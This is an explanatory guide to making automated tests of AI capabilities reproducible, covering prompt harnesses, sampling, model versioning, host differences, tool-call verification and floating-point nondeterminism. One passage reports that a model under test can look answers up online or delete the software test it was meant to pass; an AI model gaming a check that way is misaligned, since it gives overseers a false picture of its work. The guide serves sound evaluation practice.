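# How to make automated tests of AI capabilities reproducible

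## What makes a test of an AI system automated and reproducible

An automated capability test measures what an AI system can do. Software gives the system a set of tasks, grades each response and reports a score, usually the share of tasks the system got right. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or, for systems that operate a computer, whole jobs such as finding a security flaw in a program. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and government testing bodies use them as evidence about whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

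"Automated" refers to the grading. An evaluation is automated when no person directly judges whether each individual answer is correct, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. People still pick the questions, write the grading rule and, ideally, read some of the results.

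Two competent teams can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, partly by chance and otherwise because their protocols differ. A protocol is the full set of choices under which a test runs: the questions, the wording around them, the settings, the tools, the limits and the grading. Following one question through a test shows how many choices there are.

### One question, from start to finish

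Suppose the item (one question or task in a test) reads: "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer on file is 29.

A program called the harness wraps each test item in a prompt before the model sees it. The harness adds instructions (such as "think step by step"), perhaps a few worked examples, and the special markers that the model's developer used in training to show where a user's message starts and ends. Each of these can change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five worked examples before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and changed only the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, even though the model's knowledge was the same in every run. The experiment covered only one small open model and five orderings, so the 34-point range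 is not an estimate of the typical effect.

The prompt then goes to a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which runs inside serving software on particular chips. The choice of serving software can also affect the score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who changed only that software and kept the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware fixed. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much like the one about Ana's pencils, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs.

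The model produces its response one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The response ends when the model outputs a stop marker or reaches the tester's cap on the number of tokens. If it reaches the cap first, the text may break off before the final answer, for example at "3 × 12 =".

Suppose the model responds, "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29, so Ana has 29 pencils left." The harness must then extract the answer. One common rule takes the last number, which here is 29. If the model had added "that's more than 2 full boxes!", the same rule would give 2. A rule that takes the number after the first equals sign gives 36. The grader then compares the extracted answer with the one on file, and someone must have decided beforehand whether "29.0" and "twenty-nine" count. For answers with no single right form, the grader may be a program that runs the model's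 code, or another language model acting as an AI judge. Each item gets a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average over all items.

An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, so the middle of this chain repeats. A scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory, carries out each command the model writes and includes the result in the next prompt. A slow website or a missing file at one step can therefore change every later step.

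### How a model picks its next token

At each step a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, higher for tokens that fit better. The serving software converts these numbers into probabilities and then, usually, draws one token at random according to them. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the number *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

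where the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between the numbers, so the favourite gets nearly all the probability; a large *T* shrinks the gaps. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with the numbers 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token at 2 | Token at 1 | Token at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
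| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token every time. Two other common settings trim the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Small amounts of randomness add up quickly, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. Verma's test model used about 290 tokens for a typical GSM8K answer. If the most likely token had a 99% chance of being chosen at each step, the chance of the model choosing it every time would be 0.99 to the power 290, or about 5%. So at ordinary temperatures, the wording normally differs from run to run.

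Differently worded answers can get the same grade, since a model can write out a sum in many ways and still reach 29. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from the Stanford AIMS Lab, says that repeated sampling usually changes little on items with a plain right or wrong answer, and more on essays, summaries and code. The main concern is items at the edge of the model's ability, where it may find the right approach on one run and miss it on the next.

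Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the same request can still get different answers because of how servers process requests together. The setting may also be unavailable. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its notes on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 that the model no longer accepts temperature, top-p or top-k. If a request includes them, OpenRouter ignores them without returning an error, so a tester could report "temperature 0" in the methods section when the setting never took effect.

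### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Research communities define "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways and use the two words interchangeably, as Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They start from the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery, under which a result is reproducible if another team gets it with the original team's materials, and replicable if another team gets it with materials of its own. The US National Academies defined reproducibility in 2019 as "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods", a well-known definition that *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) takes as its starting point. This definition doesn't specify which results must be consistent, or how consistent they must be. It is more useful to ask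 what has to come out the same when a test is repeated.

The strictest standard of reproducibility requires a repeated test to produce the same outputs, token for token. Debugging needs this. If a score drops by three points after a software update, an engineer who can replay the old run exactly can undo the changes one by one until the old text returns, and so find the change responsible. When outputs differ on every run, the engineer can't distinguish the bug's effects from random variation. Audits of a single incident need exact replay for much the same reason. However, exact replay takes a lot of work. Verma's list of what to record includes the model's revision, the raw bytes of the prompt, the driver versions and the other requests that the server was handling at the time, and he warns that even all of this doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

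A test that compares models only has to reproduce the score within a stated margin of error, so exact replay is unnecessary. Verma switched on prefix caching, which lets the serving software reuse work it has already done on the shared opening of several prompts, and ran three models on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. Depending on the model, between 34% and 47% of the responses changed, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1 and 2% of the questions went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. Such changes are harmless when ranking two models ten points apart, but less so when the models are one point apart.

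Angermeir and colleagues used a standard of this kind when they tried to repeat published software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They ran each study several times, calculated a 95% interval from their own results, and checked whether the published number fell inside it. Of 18 studies that came with materials, only five were complete enough to run. Two of those five reproduced partially, and none reproduced fully.

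The third possibility is that another team reaches the same conclusion with its own setup, including its own prompts, harness and perhaps questions. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, makes this the core of his definition: an experiment reproduces if independent investigators who follow the original documentation reach the same conclusion, even if their raw outputs and analysis differ. He writes that if a second team runs the same program on the same hardware, only the person pushing the button has changed. The looser standard allows more of the conditions to vary, which gives more confidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

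This standard suits safety claims. The claim that "this model cannot give a novice real help with a cyberattack" is about what will happen when other people use the model with their own prompts and tools, so it is of little use if it holds only inside one laboratory's test harness.

Two analysts with identical model outputs could still publish different results. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited his own comparison of eight open models and found two equally defensible rules for merging his repeated runs. Switching between the rules changed four of the eight rows in the results table and moved the headline figure by seven percentage points.

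### Why a failure proves less than a success

One sound example is enough to show that a system can do a task, because the claim is only that some way of getting the system to do it exists. But no number of failures under one protocol can show that the system cannot do the task, because that claim covers every way of trying, including those nobody has thought of.

The token cap is the clearest example of a setting that changes the score. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all 1,319 GSM8K questions and changed only the cap. The model scored 0.08%, or one question, with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. With a cap of 256, it scored 51.55%, and 59% of its responses hit the cap. That score is more worrying than the 0.08% because it is believable for a mediocre model, whereas anyone would notice that something was wrong with 0.08%.

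The same thing happens with higher stakes. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, memory bugs that attackers can use to take over a program. When a project named Naptime put the same model in a better scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that the model was nearly harmless in this respect would have been wrong. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it.

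A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks a skill, but how much depends on the quality of the elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. If a model with the skill would show it under a given protocol 90% of the time, a failure cuts the odds that the model has the skill by a factor of ten. If a capable model would show the skill only 10% of the time because the protocol is clumsy, a failure cuts the odds by only a tenth. Nobody observes that percentage directly, and repeating the same protocol doesn't help much, because if the token cap caused the first failure, it will cause the others too.

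Evaluators can more easily support a narrower claim, that a certain kind of attacker could not misuse a model. They don't need to know the model's full potential, only that they are better than the attacker at drawing it out. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Evaluators can have real advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. But those advantages vanish if the model's weights leak, and Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing things. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they ask regulators to make developers state and defend each such assumption, including that elicitation was adequate.

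Successes also need checking to make sure they are sound. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer. It can also, as the International Network's guidance notes, look the answer up online or delete the software test it was supposed to pass. Even a sound success shows only that the system did these tasks, which may be much less than the test's name suggests. Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning evaluations, mentions an analysis by Ivanova of two tests, one of common-sense language understanding and one of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Models did impressively on both, but did substantially worse once researchers added proper controls.

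### Repeatable and wrong

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability (or repeatability), which means getting the same reading again, from validity, which means measuring what one set out to measure. Validity requires reliability, because the readings of an unreliable test are mostly noise. But a reliable test can still be wrong, as in the Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Repeating the test won't reveal a constant error, because it is present in every run.

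Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the GSM8K questions once, saved the responses, and scored them with three different rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a special answer marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases like "the answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because in some responses it picked up a number from the middle of the working (the 36, in Ana's case). Anyone who applies the loose rule to the saved responses will get 54.59% every time, on any computer, even though that score largely reflects the rule.

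A program can grade a hundred thousand answers overnight and apply the same rule to every model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every purpose. Automation also pulls testers towards whatever a machine can score, a problem that is harder to fix than a bad extraction rule. The International Network's guidance describes this as selection pressure towards constructs that are "readily machine-scoreable". For instance, someone who wants to know whether a model gives good medical advice may end up testing whether it picks the right diagnosis from four options, because a program can mark that but can't easily mark whether a patient would have understood what to do next.

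The guidance therefore recommends that evaluators justify the use of automatic grading for each test and compare the machine's grades with human grades on a representative sample of answers. That comparison would have caught the loose rule within a few dozen responses. It would not have revealed the problem with the medical test, because the person checking would agree with the machine on every diagnosis.

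## Recording which model is being tested

A protocol starts with the name of the model, but the name alone may not fully identify the system being tested. One entry in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models read scientific images, is "Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max, with fallback)". "Max" sets how much effort the model puts in. "Fallback", if it has its usual meaning here, is a second model that takes over some of the requests. A team that reran the test on plain "Claude Sonnet 5.5" could therefore be testing a different system, even if it followed every other instruction.

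### Names that move

Companies that sell access to closed models often offer the same model under two names. A product name such as gpt-4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point at a newer version without the customer changing anything. A dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should keep pointing at the same version. Testers should use the snapshot when one is available.

It is hard to tell from outside whether snapshots really stay put, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to look. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) every hour for more than four months. Each time they asked for one token back, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model had given to its top few candidates. Those numbers wobble even when nobody has changed anything, so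 the team compared averages, 24 hourly readings against the next 24. If *ā*ᵢ is the average for token *i*, and there are *n* tokens, their measure of change is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ | *ā*ᵢ(before) − *ā*ᵢ(after) |

They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7.

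Even with that strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which is encouraging for snapshots, although a test that looks at one token after one letter could miss a subtler update. They did find a suspected change in gpt-4o as sold through Microsoft's Azure.

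Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of one during a week-long test is under 2%, but the chance that the endpoint has changed by the time another team repeats the test a year later is about 58%.

The system prompt can also change while the weights stay fixed. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. Hosts of open-weight models also sometimes add undocumented default system prompts. A test run through a consumer app therefore measures the model together with the instructions the company was using at the time.

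Evaluators need to record whether a model's safeguards were on for a similar reason. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions on dangerous biology, refuses 30 and gets 60 of the other 70 right. It scores 60%, the same as a model that answered everything and knew less. With the safeguards off, it might have scored 85%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempt to bypass them.

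Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it again, however careful the original notes were. Hosting services can also disappear. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used responses collected from Anyscale shortly before it closed its endpoints, so nobody can now repeat that part of the audit. In such cases, another team can regrade the saved outputs but can't send the model new prompts. A partial remedy is to run the same protocol on an open-weight model and keep a copy of it, so that a later team can at least check its own set-up against that model.

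### What seeds and fingerprints promise

Some commercial interfaces accept a seed, which sets the starting point for the pseudo-random numbers used to choose tokens. The same seed produces the same tokens if the token probabilities are also identical. Some interfaces also return a version fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced the response. Customers can use it to detect changes made under the same model name.

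When OpenAI introduced both options in November 2023, it promised a best effort at repeatable output but did not guarantee it. A seed controls only the random draw from the model's probabilities, and rounding and the mix of other requests on the server can change those probabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that not every host offers a seed. A service may also silently ignore the seed, just as it may ignore the temperature. Testers can check for this by sending one open-ended request ten times at temperature 1 with the same seed, then ten times with different seeds. If the same-seed answers vary as much as the others, the seed has no effect.

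A changed fingerprint is a useful warning, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that the system has stayed the same. The fingerprint covers only what the provider tracks, and providers don't always know what is running on their own servers.

### Faults on the developer's own servers

The best-documented case is from August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped on the servers that run Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them. Starting on 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. For customers using the same model through other companies' services, the peak was 0.18%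 on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A separate misconfiguration made some servers occasionally pick very unlikely tokens, such as a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. The third fault, in a compiler, could make the software drop the most probable token. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

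Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect these problems. To see how this could happen, suppose a model normally scores 80%, and a misrouted request is half as likely to get a right answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by about a third of a point, too little for an ordinary test to detect. At 16%, it drops by more than six points. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, and one long agent task could be affected throughout while the next ran normally. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised to use more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

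Providers' public incident logs help, but only after a delay. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) first listed Claude Opus 3 as affected on 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live. Anyone who tested Opus 3 in late August and checked the log the next morning would have found no mention of the problem.

### The same weights at different hosts

Open weights should make tests easier to reproduce, since anyone can download and keep a copy of the model. But large models need expensive hardware, so testers often pay hosting companies to run them, and these companies don't all run them the same way.

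Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 endpoints, covering six open-weight models, with copies the firm ran itself. The tests covered tool use, hard science questions and recall from long documents. In November 2026, 24 of the 103 scored below the reference copy by a statistically significant margin. Scores for a single model can vary widely between hosts. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, ten of the 15 hosts of that OpenAI model reached 97% to 104% of the reference score. The other five were Novita (93%), Cerebras (92%), Groq (90%), Together AI (81%) and Google Vertex (78%). Amazon's 104% is probably luck, because the index's margin of error averages about four points either way.

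Hosts also get better or worse over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) includes an earlier chart of the same model's scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Eight of eleven hosts scored 93.3%, two of them after recent improvements, and Amazon scored lowest at 80.0%. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but a tester who had excluded Amazon in 2025 would have had no good reason to keep excluding it in 2026.

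One cause of the differences is quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits (say, 4 instead of 16) so the model needs less memory and costs less to run. The rounding changes the outputs. Many other causes are more mundane. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, through many hosts, and concluded that the host is the biggest source of error in evaluations. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. Others returned empty or truncated responses, or capped the output at less than they advertised. Amazon's Bedrock didn't receive the effort setting correctly when requests came through OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts were also noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than older models. This is a problem because new models are the ones people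 most want to test.

Price is a poor guide to differences between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that most hosts of popular models charge within 5% of the official price but differ in the variants, context windows and protocols they support. The choice of interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on an agent test between its own interface and the standard chat format that most hosts copy from OpenAI.

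### What went wrong with Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases the weights of its Kimi models, and after complaints about their performance elsewhere it began testing the hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and looks at tool calls, the structured messages by which a model asks for a program to run. It checks whether each call is valid, meaning that it follows the format the tool requires. It also checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Precision, *P*, is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall, *R*, is the share of the official service's calls that the host matched. The agreement score combines them:

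*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Because the model is partly random, the official service doesn't agree perfectly even with itself. Repeated runs of the September 2025 version averaged 84%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. These are some of its results for that version from 15 November 2025:

| Where the model ran | Tool calls made | Valid calls | Agreement (*F*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
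| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |

Groq's calls were all well formed, but Groq often made them on different requests than Moonshot's official service did. Nebius made only half as many calls as Moonshot. Readers who saw only an overall benchmark score would have attributed both differences to the model.

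The result in the vLLM row was once far worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of the model on vLLM that produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The main problem was with the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model sees; the weights were fine. The template needed an option telling it to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code declared by name, and this one wasn't declared. The model therefore saw a user's message with no sign that the assistant's turn had begun, and continued writing plain text. A second fault inserted a stray fragment of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty, and a third discarded valid tool calls whose labels were in a slightly different format.

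Fixes to the template raised the count to about 1,000. Moonshot published them in the same online repository under the same model name, so "Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905" refers to both the broken set-up and the later, working one. Only the commit, the code that identifies an exact revision of the repository, distinguishes them.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's service that prevents the model from calling tools that the request doesn't offer. The official 100% is therefore the score of the weights and the Enforcer together, and hosts that scored around 72% may have been running the weights faithfully without such a component. Whether that counts as a worse copy of the model depends on whether the test is about the weights or the product.

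### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Benchmark scores are a blunt way to compare two copies of a model, because very different outputs can average out to the same score. Gao and colleagues compare the outputs themselves. They send the same 20 to 25 prompts to an interface and to a trusted copy, about ten times each, and measure how alike the responses are. The similarity *k* of two responses to one prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. With *p* and *p*′ standing for responses from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ for responses from the interface, the distance between the two is

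MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*)

If both sets come from the same model, responses are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel except for random variation. To see how large a value random variation can produce, a tester can shuffle the responses between the two sets many times, recalculating the value after each shuffle.

In simulations, the test caught altered models a median of 77% of the time across types of alteration. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Those endpoints were not necessarily worse, since the size of the difference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gaps in coding accuracy.

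Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, fingerprint models by asking them for random digits or coin flips. This works because models are bad at being random, and each model's answers are skewed in a different way. When they compared hosts that claimed to serve the same model, 14 of 15 pairs differed. Together with the 24 of 103 endpoints that scored below the reference, this suggests that hosts almost always differ detectably, but that harmful differences are much less common.

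The same methods can expose fraud. Unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", have an incentive to charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In earlier measurements that Zhang and colleagues cite, about 45.8% of these endpoints failed an identity check, and one that claimed to be GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *KBF* (2026) describes a check based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 controls with no substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a model's choice of tools instead, because small changes to the prompt rarely alter it.

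This robustness is a drawback for reproducing a score. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also change a model's output through default system prompts, sampling settings and penalties on repeated words. A good fraud detector has to ignore these changes, but someone reproducing a benchmark score can't. A tester who buys from a reseller needs a fraud check, while one who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last month needs a test that reacts to any change, like that of Chauvin and colleagues. They estimate that it costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it works only where the provider returns probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did.

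### A procedure

Before the test, write down:

- the exact model identifier, with its snapshot date or, for open weights, the repository and commit;
- the company that served the model and the interface used. On a gateway such as OpenRouter, name a single host in the request, as Moonshot's test script can, or the gateway may spread the questions over several;
- the numerical precision, context length and output cap, as far as the host discloses them, and the serving software if the tester runs the model;
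- the system prompt, every setting sent, and any seed or fingerprint;
- whether safeguards were on, and whether another model could step in;
- the date and time of each request.

The next step is to run a small check against a score that the developer has published. The International Network recommends doing this with an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which is enough to show that the pipeline works but not that the model is undamaged. A model with a true score of 90% gets five out of five 59% of the time, and a damaged copy with a true score of 70% does so 17% of the time. It is better to compare a few hundred answers, using a test whose score was published with its settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader successor to the company's first host check, reports 98.4% on AIME 2025, for example, averaged over 32 attempts at temperature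 1.0 and top-p 0.95, with a cap of 98,304 tokens. Moonshot chose AIME because long answers reveal memory bugs and quantization damage that short ones hide. Its full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Testers who only need to check tool calls can use EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a ready-made version of Moonshot's first check.

A gap of a few points between two scores may be random variation. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores from repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

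If the gap is larger than that, the tester should first look for errors, blanks, refusals and responses that break off, and retry any failed requests. Except in pathological cases, Epoch AI doesn't publish a score until no errors remain. The next step is to check that the settings took effect, such as by confirming that high effort produces longer responses than low effort. The tester should then send the same questions to the developer's own service, or to a copy of the model on the tester's own machines. If the score recovers, the tester should change hosts. If it doesn't, the harness may be at fault, and the tester should look at the exact text that reaches the model. The vLLM engineer found the missing marker by building the prompt by hand. All these checks should use public questions, because a developer's service may protect data less well than a third-party host, and private test questions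 are hard to replace once they leak.

If nothing explains the gap, evaluators should report both scores and name the host. Either way, they should repeat the small check after the full test. If it passed before and fails now, something changed during the test, and the time stamps will help show which answers to collect again.

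## Why the same request can get different answers

Even when a tester fixes the exact model, host and prompt and sets the temperature to zero, the answers can differ between runs. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), greedy decoding, the usual name for choosing tokens at temperature zero, always gives the same output for the same input only if the weights, prompt, settings and "numerical environment" all stay fixed. The numerical environment includes the order in which the chips add numbers, which keeps changing on a busy server.

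### How the order of a sum changes the total

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed count of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it has to store as 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it stores as 1010. So

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

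Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, gives an extreme case. Four numbers ranging from 0.0000000001 to 1 and their negatives should add up to zero, but adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. FP16 keeps slightly more than three, and FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the result up to 1.0078 when added to 1. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is too small to change the result.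 In FP32, both orders give the same result.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Running a language model consists largely of adding up long lists of products, so these differences reach the logits, the numbers that the software turns into token probabilities (the *z*ᵢ in the temperature formula). Usually this has no visible effect, because one token is far ahead of the rest. When only two tokens are in contention, the probability of the first is

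*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)))

and a small change *δ* in the gap between the logits changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. If *δ* is 0.1, a token at 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, and a token at 99% by only 0.1. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of chip. The size of the rounding noise was similar everywhere, but it noticeably changed only those probabilities that were well away from 0 and 1.

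Yuan and colleagues recorded one such near tie. In one run, the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run, at the same point in the same text, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the two answers diverged there. The gap between the two words' logits, calculated from these percentages, shrank by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single logit rounding to the next available value could have been enough to cause the change.

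Once the two answers differ by a token, they continue from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly such answers diverge. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server handled several together. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens after it.

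Longer answers are therefore more likely to change between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 290-token answer would stay the same 97% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer only 37%. Reasoning models often produce outputs of that length because they write out long working before they answer. According to Yuan and colleagues, they also have more near ties between candidate tokens.

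### Threads or server load?

GPUs, the chips that run these models, split a large sum among many threads, or streams of work that run at the same time. Yuan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that thread scheduling determines the order of the additions. By their account, a thread that finishes slightly early can change the total, so results vary even when the chip repeats the same job.

Three months later, an article by Thinking Machines Lab quoted a sentence from their paper as an example of a common explanation that misses the real cause. The forward pass (the calculation that produces the next token's logits) normally has no step that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, although some GPU programs do this. In the article, the lab multiplies the same two large BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same result, to the last bit, every time. Fang, Jiang and colleagues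 (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, also got exactly repeatable results when they held everything fixed, though they studied diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

Servers process requests in groups called batches, because a GPU working on one request at a time would be mostly idle. When the number of requests in a batch changes, the software splits up its sums differently, and each request can get slightly different logits. No information passes between customers, but a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The server would return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but a customer has no way to arrange that.

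*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism by summing a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two processors. If the row is alone in its batch, the software splits it so that both processors have work, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, and the software computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 adds up to 1010 by the first method and 1000 by the second.

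The main experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they compare different batch sizes and different hardware, and both accounts predict differences in those comparisons. Removing the dependence on batch size eliminated the variation, even with the threads and low precision left in place, which is stronger evidence for the batch-size account. Low precision still matters because it determines how large the differences are once the order changes.

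### Where batch size enters the calculation

A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests share the batch. Most steps in a language model treat each number separately and are already batch-invariant. Three kinds of step add numbers together, and each needs its own fix.

Normalization rescales the list of several thousand numbers that represents a token. The usual version, RMSNorm, computes

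*y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / √((1/*d*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ²)

where *d* is the length of the list and the *w*ᵢ are weights from training. The sum of squares is the sensitive part. With a large batch, each processor core takes whole lists and adds each one from start to finish. With a small batch, cores would be left over, so the software splits each list among several of them. The simplest fix is never to split, and to accept that some cores are idle when the batch is small. This costs little, because small batches finish quickly anyway.

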